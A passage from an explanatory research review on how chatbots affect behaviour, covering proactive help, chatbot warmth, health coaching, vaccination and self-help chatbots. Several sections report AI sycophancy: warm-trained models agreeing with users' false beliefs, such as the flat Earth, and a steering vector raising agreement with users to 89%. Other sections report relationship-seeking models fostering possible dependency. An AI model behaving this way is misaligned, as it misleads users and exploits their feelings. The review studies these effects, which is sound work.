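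This experiment does not isolate the effect of speaking first. The round without feedback always came first and left out the health information, so the information itself may have made people reconsider. The two kinds of feedback differed in timing and content as well as in whether the assistant asked permission. A better experiment would give everyone the same fact about the same dish, unasked for some people and on request for others.

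Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, came closer to holding the help constant, but their participants only imagined receiving it. In the first experiment, 761 American workers read that they were preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others read that ChatGPT or the colleague offered it unasked. They then rated how much the help threatened their sense of competence ("self-threat") and how willing they would be to accept it. The second experiment, with 571 workers, used an AI add-on for PowerPoint. The unasked help was either an offer that the worker could accept or a draft that the AI had already made.

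| Experiment | Help | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Colleague, requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| First | Colleague, unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| First | ChatGPT, requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| First | ChatGPT, unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| Second | AI add-on, requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| Second | AI add-on, unasked offer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| Second | AI add-on, unasked draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

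People found unrequested help from ChatGPT slightly more threatening than help they had asked for (by about 0.24 SD), and they were less willing to accept it (by about 0.34 SD). The difference in threat was much larger for help from a colleague, about 0.81 SD, mainly because people hardly minded a colleague's help when they had requested it. Unrequested help was about equally threatening from a colleague and from ChatGPT.

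The second experiment casts doubt on the common remedy of having the chatbot ask before it acts. The offer was no less threatening than the finished draft. Given the experiment's margin of error, asking first probably reduces the threat by no more than about 0.14 SD, if at all. In the Food Genie results, asking permission also made no reliable difference to ratings or behaviour, although more people said they preferred it. A request for permission is itself an interruption, and it may offer nothing useful. Participants in *ProAgent* also complained that rival systems often asked whether they needed help instead of simply giving useful information.

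The experiments leave open whether chatbots should wait for a request. Participants who imagined asking for help were imagining that they already wanted it, so some of the gap in willingness may reflect how much people wanted help rather than a dislike of being approached. The experiments also compared unrequested help with requested help, but the realistic alternative is often no help. If one in ten employees would ask for help and half would accept an offer, offering it would help five times as many people, even if it put some employees off. Harari and Amir also measured only stated intentions, so their results don't show whether people would turn down help in practice.

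### Testing one prompt at a time

Researchers can measure the effect of prompts on behaviour with a micro-randomised trial. Everyone in the trial has the chatbot, which randomly sends or withholds a prompt on each possible occasion, so the same person may get one at noon and none at three o'clock. Researchers exclude from the randomisation any occasion when a prompt would be unsafe, such as when the person is driving.

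In a hypothetical study, 200 people use an exercise chatbot for six weeks. Four times a day, the software has a 50% chance of suggesting a walk, and the phone counts the person's steps over the next half hour whether or not a suggestion was made. The effect of a prompt is the average step count after a prompt minus the average after no prompt.

| Week | Steps after a prompt | Steps after silence | Effect of a prompt |
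|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 250 | 60 |
| 3 | 290 | 250 | 40 |
| 6 | 260 | 250 | 10 |

Prompts were assigned to occasions at random, so the 60 extra steps in the first week are an estimate of their causal effect. That effect then falls by 10 steps a week, so the prompts have almost stopped working by the sixth week, even though the six-week average is 35 steps.

The design is efficient because each person supplies many comparisons. With 200 people there are 5,600 occasions a week, about half of them with a prompt. If the half-hour counts have an SD of 500 steps, the margin of error for one week's effect is roughly 26 steps. The first week's effect is clearly above zero, but the last week's could be due to chance. A real analysis would also have to account for many of the occasions coming from the same person. Researchers could also compare the effects at noon and in the evening to decide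 when the chatbot should interrupt.

The measured effect may shrink because people have learned to ignore the prompts, which is the likelier explanation here because the count after silence stays at 250. But it would also shrink if the chatbot had succeeded in building a habit, because people would then walk more even when it was silent, and the count after silence would rise towards the count after a prompt.

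Half an hour is also too short to show whether the extra steps after each prompt add up to more steps in the day. Someone who walks at noon because of a prompt may skip the walk they would have taken that evening. To find out whether the chatbot gets people to walk more overall, researchers still need a comparison group that doesn't have it.

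## Does it matter if the chatbot responds to feelings?

People like a chatbot more and grow more attached to it when it behaves warmly. But in a trial with about 2,000 people, their emotional and social health was no better after a month with a warmer chatbot than after a month with a colder one. Few studies have measured whether warmth changes what people do.

### Detecting, adapting and expressing

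A chatbot's emotional intelligence includes detecting emotion, adapting to it and expressing it, and a chatbot can do some of these without the others. Suppose someone writes to an exercise coach, "Missed my walk again. I'm useless." Detecting emotion means recognizing that the user is discouraged. Adapting means changing the reply in response, for example by suggesting a five-minute walk tomorrow instead of half an hour. Expressing emotion means using the language of someone who feels something, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that." A coach could suggest the shorter walk without expressing sympathy, and a chatbot that greets everyone with "I'm so excited to see you!" expresses emotion without detecting any.

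An LLM that works by text can't see a face or hear a voice, so it can detect feelings only from the user's words. It has less evidence of distress when the user hides it. The model writes a reply by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next, given the conversation so far. It learned these likelihoods from text in which people usually answer sad messages differently from cheerful ones, so "I'm useless" makes consoling words more likely. The same calculation can therefore both detect a feeling and adapt the reply to it, though a developer can also have the model name the emotion first. Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* mentions earlier research in which LLM-based tools could identify a person's emotional state.

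Expressing emotion is a matter of style, which developers can request. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary chatbot replies to make them warmer. In their instructions, published in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they told it to acknowledge the user's feelings, which is adaptation, and to use "caring, personal language", which is expression. Most experiments combine these abilities in this way, so they can't show which one caused the effect.

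### A month with a warmer model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled a chatbot's warmth with unusual precision. Each layer of an LLM represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to one layer's activations to push the replies in a chosen direction. If h is the activations and v is the vector, the next layer receives h + λv, where λ sets the strength and direction of the push. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

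To find the vector v, the researchers generated about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. In the relationship-seeking replies, the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, shared personal details and showed an interest in its bond with the user. An algorithm adjusted v until adding it made such replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. The researchers then applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available LLM, at five settings from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and sociable).

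Telling the model to be friendly would have been simpler than steering it, but users can undo such an instruction. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to one version of the model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy, with a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Differences are in percentage points of the scale, except for the health scores.

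| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How helpful the model was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (could be chance) |

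Only people assigned to emotional topics rated their mood, which they did before and after each conversation. The mood lift from relationship-seeking models faded with use. Mood after talking to these models fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with 0.04 for the others, which implies that the gap shrank from about 3.3 points at the start to 1.8 at the end. The relationship-seeking models' lead in engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

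The trial found no effect of the warmer versions on emotional or social health, and its estimates were precise enough to all but rule out even a small average benefit (0.2 SD), at least over a month. The margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 SD either way, and the highest plausible benefit to social health was 0.10 SD. The trial also rules out a small average harm. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 SD). A comparison with a group that talked to the AI only once suggests that the policy conversations helped a little, rather than the emotional ones doing harm, but the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

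Attachment was strongest at the moderate setting, λ = 0.5, and weaker at the maximum. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people find extreme displays of emotion from a machine off-putting. The researchers also scored 100 LLMs released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of about 0.28, already fairly close to the one that produced the most attachment.

More worryingly, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one. This definition of dependency is loose, because it counts any rise in sadness at the end of the week's conversations together with any fall in liking. Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants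 were about to lose the chatbot.

The warmer models also changed users' beliefs about AI. Their users saw the model as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14.5 points. They rated AI assistants in general as seeming more conscious, by 11.0 points, and as more likely to actually be conscious, by 4.9 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect on how likely users thought it was that AI assistants are actually conscious.

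It is less clear which part of the warmth had these effects. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, or inclined to agree with users. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, though the trial used a narrower range of λ. Some participants may have felt understood because the model agreed with them.

### Seeing a chatbot as human-like

Everyone in that month-long trial used a chatbot, so it offers little evidence on whether a companion chatbot is better than none. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) addressed this in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing online word games such as Wordle, and analysed the 155 who finished.

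The groups did not differ reliably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the margin of error was roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

Replika's users reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, though not after three. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a greater desire to connect with other people. But participants were asked only whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so some may have had Replika in mind.

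People who saw Replika as more human-like, for example as conscious or able to feel love, reported that it had affected their social lives more (a rank correlation of 0.52). They mostly described the effect as positive. Guingrich and Graziano propose that wanting company leads people to see the chatbot as more human-like, which in turn leads the conversations to carry over into their relationships.

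The trial supports this chain only weakly, because the researchers did not randomly vary how human-like Replika seemed. Someone who enjoys Replika may rate it highly on every question. Two of the trial's results suggest this. How human-like people found Replika was not reliably related to their scores on a separate scale of social health. And although word games have no feelings to share, players who saw them as more human-like also reported larger social effects (0.33).

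### Friendly delivery of false advice

A friendly manner can make bad advice more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 adults they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the experiment, all participants went through the same scripted dialogue, but one version added greetings and small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter.

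People found the false information more credible when it came from the more conversational version (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. Век reports that the conversational style did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective.

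The experiment also tested ways to restore caution. Some participants saw a small warning, some had to press a button to check the information, some could choose whether to press it, and the rest had no such option. The warning alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Half of those given the choice pressed it (61 of 122). They may have been more sceptical to begin with, so the group that had to press it is a fairer test of whether checking lowers trust.

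The script did not respond to anyone's feelings, so the study is evidence about conversational style more than emotional intelligence. It measured trust and credibility, and a person who rates a claim about ginger as more credible may still follow their doctor's advice.

### Warmth and accuracy

Liao and Sundar planted the errors themselves, but making a model warmer can also increase its errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five LLMs on warmer replies, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average.

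The gap grew to 11.9 points when the question included a sentence expressing sadness. That sentence doesn't affect the right answer, so the warm models were changing the substance of their replies as well as the tone. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, and a warm model offered sympathy and agreed.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the LLMs on cold replies. The error rates of these versions ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower, so warmth is the most likely cause of the decline in accuracy. False examples in the training data are an unlikely cause, because the instructions for rewriting the replies required every fact to stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid contradicting others when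 they write warmly, and that the models learned the two together.

Their results don't show that every warm chatbot is less accurate. They used one simple training method on models that are now old, and developers could train for warmth and accuracy together. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect. But a developer who relied on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics could miss the problem, because the warm versions did about as well on them as the originals, except that the smallest model did worse on knowledge.

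### Empathy from a known machine

Kind words may mean less to people who know a machine wrote them. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) summarises nine studies by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, with more than 6,000 participants. People rated the same AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them.

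*AI-Generated Empathy*, a research review, concludes that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human writing, but rate a text lower if they believe it came from an AI. The two effects can cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people who knew the true source of the text felt equally heard by an AI and a human.

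In most of these studies, researchers decided who received which reply, but in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose the source themselves. In three of the four studies, they imagined an event such as a father's sudden death, chose a card deck labelled "HUMAN" or "AI", and read a reply that actually came from that source. The fourth study used events from participants' own lives. Participants chose humans more often, but rated the replies they received from AI higher than those they received from humans.

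The ratings are harder to interpret than the choices. People rated only the source they had picked, so the AI's scores come disproportionately from those who were willing to try it. In the first study, five undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, which makes them a weak standard for human empathy. The third study used better human replies, including some by trained crisis responders.

Whether people think they are talking to an AI seems to matter less when a chatbot offers facts rather than comfort. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment in which an AI's arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 percentage points, whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to an expert. Evidence can be just as good when it comes from a machine, but sympathy may be valuable partly because the person receiving it believes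 that somebody cares.

### Does it change what people do?

Several of these studies recorded actions, but none showed that responding to feelings caused people to behave differently in the rest of their lives.

| Study | What was compared | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models | Staying to say goodbye | No reliable average difference |
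| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | Continuing after the study (self-reported) | 22% with Replika, 62% with word games |
| Liao and Sundar | Conversational and plain styles | Checking a health claim | Half of those with a free choice did so |
| Wenger and colleagues | Human and AI sources | Choosing whose reply to read | People chose humans more often |

44% of participants stayed to say goodbye to the chatbot, giving up their time when they could have ended the study at once for the same pay. But this measures attachment to the chatbot, as does continued use. Wenger and colleagues found that people mostly did not choose the source whose replies they rated more highly, so it is risky to infer behaviour from ratings.

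Kirk and colleagues came closest to measuring everyday behaviour when they asked participants each week whether they had used the AI's information or acted on its advice. They combined the answers with those to a question about wanting to talk to the AI between sessions. The combined score was 2.7 points higher for relationship-seeking models, but the difference could reflect a stronger wish to talk to the AI rather than more use of its information or advice.

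The older trial of the exercise coach Laura was a more direct test because it counted participants' steps, and it found no reliable difference between the sociable coach and the plain one. A tutor that detects frustration might still keep a student working, and a cheerful service chatbot might still make a sale, but the finding that people enjoy warmth doesn't establish either effect.

Kirk and colleagues also had participants talk with the model once a week about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. They plan to publish those results separately. Because they varied the model's warmth at random, the donations could show whether a warmer chatbot is better at getting people to act.

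## Can chatbots change health habits?

Chatbots probably get people to exercise a little more for a few weeks, though most of the evidence comes from small trials of systems built before LLMs became common. Chatbots have also raised vaccination rates, especially by making it easier for willing people to get vaccinated. Trials have not yet established that an LLM does either job better than a simpler program or a good leaflet.

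### How a coaching chatbot works

Human and automated health coaches use methods that psychologists call behaviour change techniques. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of chatbots on lifestyle behaviours* (Singh, Olds and colleagues, 2023) covers 19 trials of chatbots for exercise, diet and sleep. The most common techniques included goal-setting, self-monitoring, feedback and help with obstacles, which work together in a loop. A user sets a goal, such as a 20-minute walk three times a week, and records each walk. The chatbot compares the record with the goal and reports the user's progress. If the user is falling short, it asks why and suggests a change of plan.

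The loop is of little use to someone who isn't sure they want to change. For such people, counsellors use motivational interviewing, which draws out a person's own reasons to change instead of supplying reasons. *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (Shenoi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages of a session: engaging (building trust), focusing (agreeing on what to change), evoking (drawing out reasons) and planning. The counsellor asks open questions, affirms the person's strengths, reflects back what they have said and sums up, aiming to hear more "change talk", such as "I'd like to sleep better", and less "sustain talk", which defends the present habit. By contrast, the most persuasive LLMs in the political experiments supplied the reasons themselves.

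In an invented exchange, Marta tells a coaching chatbot that she ought to walk more but is worn out after work. The chatbot replies, "You want to be more active, but by evening you've got nothing left" (a reflection). It then asks, "What would you like to be able to do that you can't do now?" (an open question). Marta says she would like to climb the stairs to her flat without stopping (change talk). The chatbot asks what time of day she has the most energy (planning), and Marta decides to walk for ten minutes at lunchtime on Monday, Wednesday and Friday (goal-setting). She ticks off each walk in the app (self-monitoring). On Friday evening the chatbot writes, "You managed two walks out of three" (feedback), and asks what stopped her on Wednesday (problem-solving).

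A rule-based chatbot can't reflect back much of what a user says. An LLM can, but it may stray from its task in a long conversation. Shenoi and colleagues therefore built Aimi, a coach whose LLM handles each message in three steps. It identifies which of four stages the conversation has reached, picks a strategy for that stage, and writes the reply.

In a test of Aimi, an LLM chatbot, 18 adults in Singapore pretended to be inactive and chatted with it, with a newly trained human coach and with a rule-based chatbot. An expert who rated the transcripts found the most change talk, meaning statements in favour of changing, in Aimi's sessions. The median was 91%, against 73% for the human coach and 67% for the rule-based chatbot. This suggests that an LLM can hold this kind of conversation. But the participants were acting, and 12 of them already met exercise guidelines, so the test can't show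 whether such chats lead inactive people to exercise more.

### What the pooled trials found

Singh and colleagues' best-known figure is a gain of 735 steps a day, which comes from comparing the same people before and after they used a chatbot. Some of the studies had no comparison group, so part of the gain may have had other causes. In the Laura trial, people who didn't use Laura also walked more.

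Singh and colleagues also analysed the randomised trials separately, comparing chatbot users with people who received usual care. Those results are a better guide.

| Outcome | Change from before to after, all studies | Difference from usual care, randomised trials |
|---|---|---|
| Total physical activity | 0.28 SD | 0.27 SD |
| Daily steps | 0.28 SD (735 steps) | 0.18 SD (could be chance) |
| Fruit and vegetables | 0.59 SD (1 serving a day) | 0.52 SD (0.97 servings a day) |

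The estimate for total activity hardly changes, but the one for steps falls by about a third. If 0.28 SD corresponds to 735 steps, 0.18 SD is roughly 470. Even that could be worth having. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* cites research that links an extra 500 steps a day to cardiovascular benefits, and notes that the average American takes only 4,700. The result for fruit and vegetables comes from just three randomised trials with 227 people, so although it looks more impressive, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.8 servings a day.

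Singh and colleagues gave chatbots the top grade of recommendation for physical activity and for eating fruit and vegetables. Under the scheme they used, consistent randomised trials are enough for that grade, even if they are small or flawed. On a separate scale of study quality, they rated 14 of the 19 trials as weak. More than half had 75 participants or fewer.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) included only randomised trials and found a smaller effect on health behaviours, 0.11 SD, among adolescents and young adults. Singh and colleagues also included uncontrolled studies, but these can't explain the gap, because the randomised trials alone gave 0.27 SD for activity.

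A more likely explanation is that the two reviews measured different things. Feng and colleagues combined nine outcomes from six trials, including not smoking, stress management, mindfulness and coping with pain, but not exercise or diet. The comparison groups also differed. Some of Feng's trials had active controls, and chatbots had smaller effects in these than in trials where the comparison group got nothing. Chance may also be enough to explain the gap between the two estimates, which is 0.16 SD with a margin of error of about 0.21. The reviews therefore give little reason to think chatbots work less well for young people.

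Both reviews rely heavily on self-reported data. Feng and colleagues rated 25 of their 31 trials at high risk of bias, partly because participants who knew they had been using a chatbot reported their own results. Singh and colleagues found no reliable difference between trials that measured activity with devices and those that used self-report, but they had too few trials to detect a modest difference.

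Feng and colleagues also found larger effects on behaviour for chatbots that sent reminders. This fits the idea that messaging users first helps those who would otherwise forget, though the trials with reminders may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Neither review includes much evidence on LLMs. Singh and colleagues' search ended in September 2022, and only three of Feng and colleagues' 31 trials tested chatbots that generated their own replies. The pooled figures for activity and diet therefore come mostly from older systems.

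### Trials of LLM coaches

Many studies of LLM coaches are pilots, which check whether people will use a chatbot and are usually too small to show whether it changes their habits. A trial needs about 215 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.27 standard deviations (SD). With 18 in each group, the true effect would have to be more than 0.9 SD to have the same chance of being detected.

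In a 36-person pilot by Oh and colleagues (2025), described in the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, participants who used a conversational chatbot were more active than the control group. A trial that small can reach statistical significance only if the measured difference is large, so a significant result probably overstates the true effect.

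*Bloom* (2025) tested an LLM activity coach and measured exercise with wearable devices. Participants took about 1,680 more steps a day during the study than before it, and exercised for 13 minutes longer. But the group with the LLM gained 692 fewer steps a day than the control group. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,540 fewer steps to 150 more, so the coach is unlikely to have added much walking.

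The control group in *Bloom* also made exercise plans, so the comparison tests only what the LLM added. People with the LLM planned an average of 3.8 types of activity, compared with 2.5 in the control group, but there was no reliable evidence that they exercised more.

For smoking, the evidence is better for scripted chatbots than for LLMs. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of six trials, mostly small and of mixed quality, in which chatbots raised the odds of quitting by 66%. If 10% of smokers would quit without a chatbot, about 16% would quit with one.

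Abroms and colleagues' study of an LLM chatbot, BeFreeBot, was a pilot with 23 smokers and no control group. After four weeks, seven of them (30%) said they had not smoked in the past week. This result can't be attributed to BeFreeBot, because everyone also received a text-messaging programme modelled on others that have doubled people's chances of quitting. The pilot was more informative about the chatbot's replies. Sixteen participants texted it at least once, and none of its 328 replies contradicted official US guidelines on quitting.

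On alcohol, Shenoi and colleagues cite research on LLMs that deliver motivational interviewing, and note that most evaluations of LLM interviewers rely on simulated users or have no human coach for comparison. Tests with simulated drinkers can show whether an LLM uses the method properly, but they can't show whether it helps people drink less.

Newer systems have not yet been shown to change health habits. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), clinicians and lifestyle coaches rated an AI's exercise and health plans without knowing their source, but the study left the effect on people's habits to future work. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a randomised trial of an app-based activity assistant, and the trial could provide more direct evidence.

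### Vaccination and the choice of comparison group

Vaccination is a good test of what a chatbot adds, because health agencies already have leaflets and reminders to compare the chatbot with, and clinics record who attends.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. None had a child they knew to be vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to receive no message or to spend at least three minutes either reading government information or talking to GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot used the model's ordinary style, and the other kept to three sentences per message. The researchers gave both versions the parent's main reason for not vaccinating so that they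 could tailor their arguments.

Immediately afterwards, parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within a year. Compared with no message, the government information raised intention by 0.53 standard deviations, the ordinary chatbot by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. The chatbots did better than no message, but no better than the government information parents could already get. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," says Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior author, in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*.

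Even these results may overstate how well the chatbots did. In the two chatbot groups, 72 parents started the second survey but left before giving their rating, compared with 20 in the other two groups. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, but this can't fully correct for any parents who left because the chatbot annoyed them.

After 45 days, only parents who had read the government information were still more inclined to vaccinate than the no-message group, by 0.17 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that the government information had a longer-lasting effect than the chatbots, because nearly a third of the parents did not answer the final survey.

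No group reported more vaccinations than the no-message group, and American parents were no more likely to click a link to book one. Clicks measure behaviour directly, but the vaccination result is less conclusive. By day 45, parents had reported 82 vaccinations across all four groups, about 9% of those who answered. With so few vaccinations, the trial could easily have missed an increase of five percentage points.

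Intentions are also easier to change when the action is less demanding. Sehgal and colleagues mention a cancer screening study in which an LLM chatbot made people more willing to take a stool test, but not to have a colonoscopy.

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* seems to contradict these findings. In this trial, brief conversations with GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions more than a US government brochure did. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and that the researchers measured intentions in the same session. The extra time is not necessarily an unfair advantage, since a chatbot could be useful because it holds people's attention. In Sehgal and colleagues' own trial, though, parents chose to spend 69 seconds longer with the ordinary chatbot than with the leaflet, and the chatbot had no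 larger effect.

Three other trials verified vaccinations with records or receipts. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Chinese parents of girls in middle school two weeks' access to a chatbot built on GPT-4. In *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, Brown, Barrera and colleagues (2024) messaged adults eligible for another COVID-19 dose. Their menu-based WhatsApp chatbot helped people find a nearby vaccination centre, asked them to choose a day and reminded them the day before. In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a largely scripted chatbot with people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong.

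| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Vaccinated in comparison group | Vaccinated in chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 2,671 | Usual care | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Brown and colleagues | 249,705 in three groups | No message | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Brown and colleagues | Same trial | One-way reminder | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 374 | Standard video, sent by a chatbot | 18.7% | 29.4% |

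Hou and colleagues' headline result, 7.1% in the chatbot group against 1.8% in the comparison group, is larger than the one in the table because it includes appointments that parents said they had made. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group. Appointments still matter here because the vaccine most parents preferred was scarce, and the wait could be six months or more.

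The chatbot in China increased vaccination without making parents more willing to vaccinate, whereas Sehgal and colleagues' chatbots raised intentions but had no detectable effect on behaviour. Parents' initial willingness may explain the difference. About 74% of the Chinese parents in the chatbot group were already willing, so practical information may have been enough to get some of them to act. Parents in Sehgal and colleagues' study began with an average intention of 27 out of 100. Similarly, in the petition experiments, signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause.

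Reminders are another possible explanation. Coordinators sent the Chinese parents a link to the chatbot every four days, while the comparison group received no extra messages. Those messages could have prompted some vaccinations even if nobody had opened the chatbot.

The trial in Argentina can separate the effect of a reminder from that of a chatbot, because one group received a single reminder and no chatbot. The reminder raised vaccination by 0.57 percentage points and the chatbot by 1.56, so a plain message could account for over a third of the chatbot's effect. The conversation, the help with finding a centre, the choice of a day or the second reminder may explain the rest, but the trial did not test these separately. At an estimated $46 per additional vaccination, the chatbot may be worthwhile whichever of these caused the increase. But Brown and colleagues included only people who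 had already had at least one dose, so the trial provides no evidence that a chatbot can persuade people who refuse vaccines.

In Hong Kong, both groups heard from a chatbot, so the gap of 10.7 percentage points in vaccination rates reflects what Wang and colleagues' version added. Their chatbot answered questions immediately, chose videos based on whether someone intended to get vaccinated, and helped people who were ready to get vaccinated choose a time and place. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent in a receipt. The margin of error is wide, so the true gain could be as small as two points.

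Another chatbot trial in Hong Kong, *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, reported that about 68% of South Asian participants in the chatbot group got a flu vaccine, compared with 2% in the control group. This difference is so much larger than in the other trials that the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Success with vaccination may not carry over to exercise or diet. Vaccination takes one or a few appointments, and a well-timed prompt needs to work only once for each. Someone who wants to stay active has to keep choosing to walk, perhaps long after the chatbot's messages have become easy to ignore. Singh and colleagues had too little follow-up data to pool, so their review doesn't show whether people kept walking after the trials ended.

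## What do self-help and advice chatbots change?

After a few weeks with a self-help chatbot, people with symptoms of depression usually report feeling better than people who got no help. It is much less clear that a chatbot helps them more than a good workbook. Many people also say they act on a chatbot's advice about their health, work or relationships, but most of the evidence for this is self-reported.

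### From scripts to LLMs

Many self-help chatbots teach cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which trains people to notice and change the thoughts and habits that keep them depressed or anxious. For example, someone who thinks "I ruin everything" learns to spot the exaggeration and write down a fairer version.

Woebot, launched in 2017, guided people through such exercises with a script. It asked how they felt, followed a decision tree to a suitable exercise, and started a conversation every day or two. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, gave 70 students either two weeks of Woebot or an e-book about depression. Woebot's users were 0.44 SD less depressed than the e-book group afterward, and the researchers concluded that chatbots were an effective way to deliver CBT. The evidence was weak, because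 the groups did not differ in anxiety, 31% of the e-book group dropped out compared with 9% of the Woebot group, and Darcy had founded the company behind Woebot. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) gave 30 June 2025 as the app's last day. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulatory requirements, so the closure is not evidence that Woebot failed to help its users.

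Before closing the Woebot app, the company tested a version in which an LLM wrote some of the replies. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 160 adults to use either this version or a scripted one for two weeks. Users confirmed that the LLM version had described their problems correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the scripted version. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied and felt a similar bond with Woebot. The researchers did not report whether either version relieved symptoms.

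Researchers at Dartmouth College measured symptoms in their trial of Therabot, an LLM chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), they recruited 210 adults who reported significant symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot, prompting them to use it every day for four weeks, and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

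The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire measures how often people have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks, on a scale from 0 to 27. After four weeks, the average score had fallen by 6.13 points with Therabot and by 2.63 points on the waiting list, so the estimated benefit of having Therabot is 3.5 points. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also fell more with Therabot, and the advantage remained after another four weeks without prompts.

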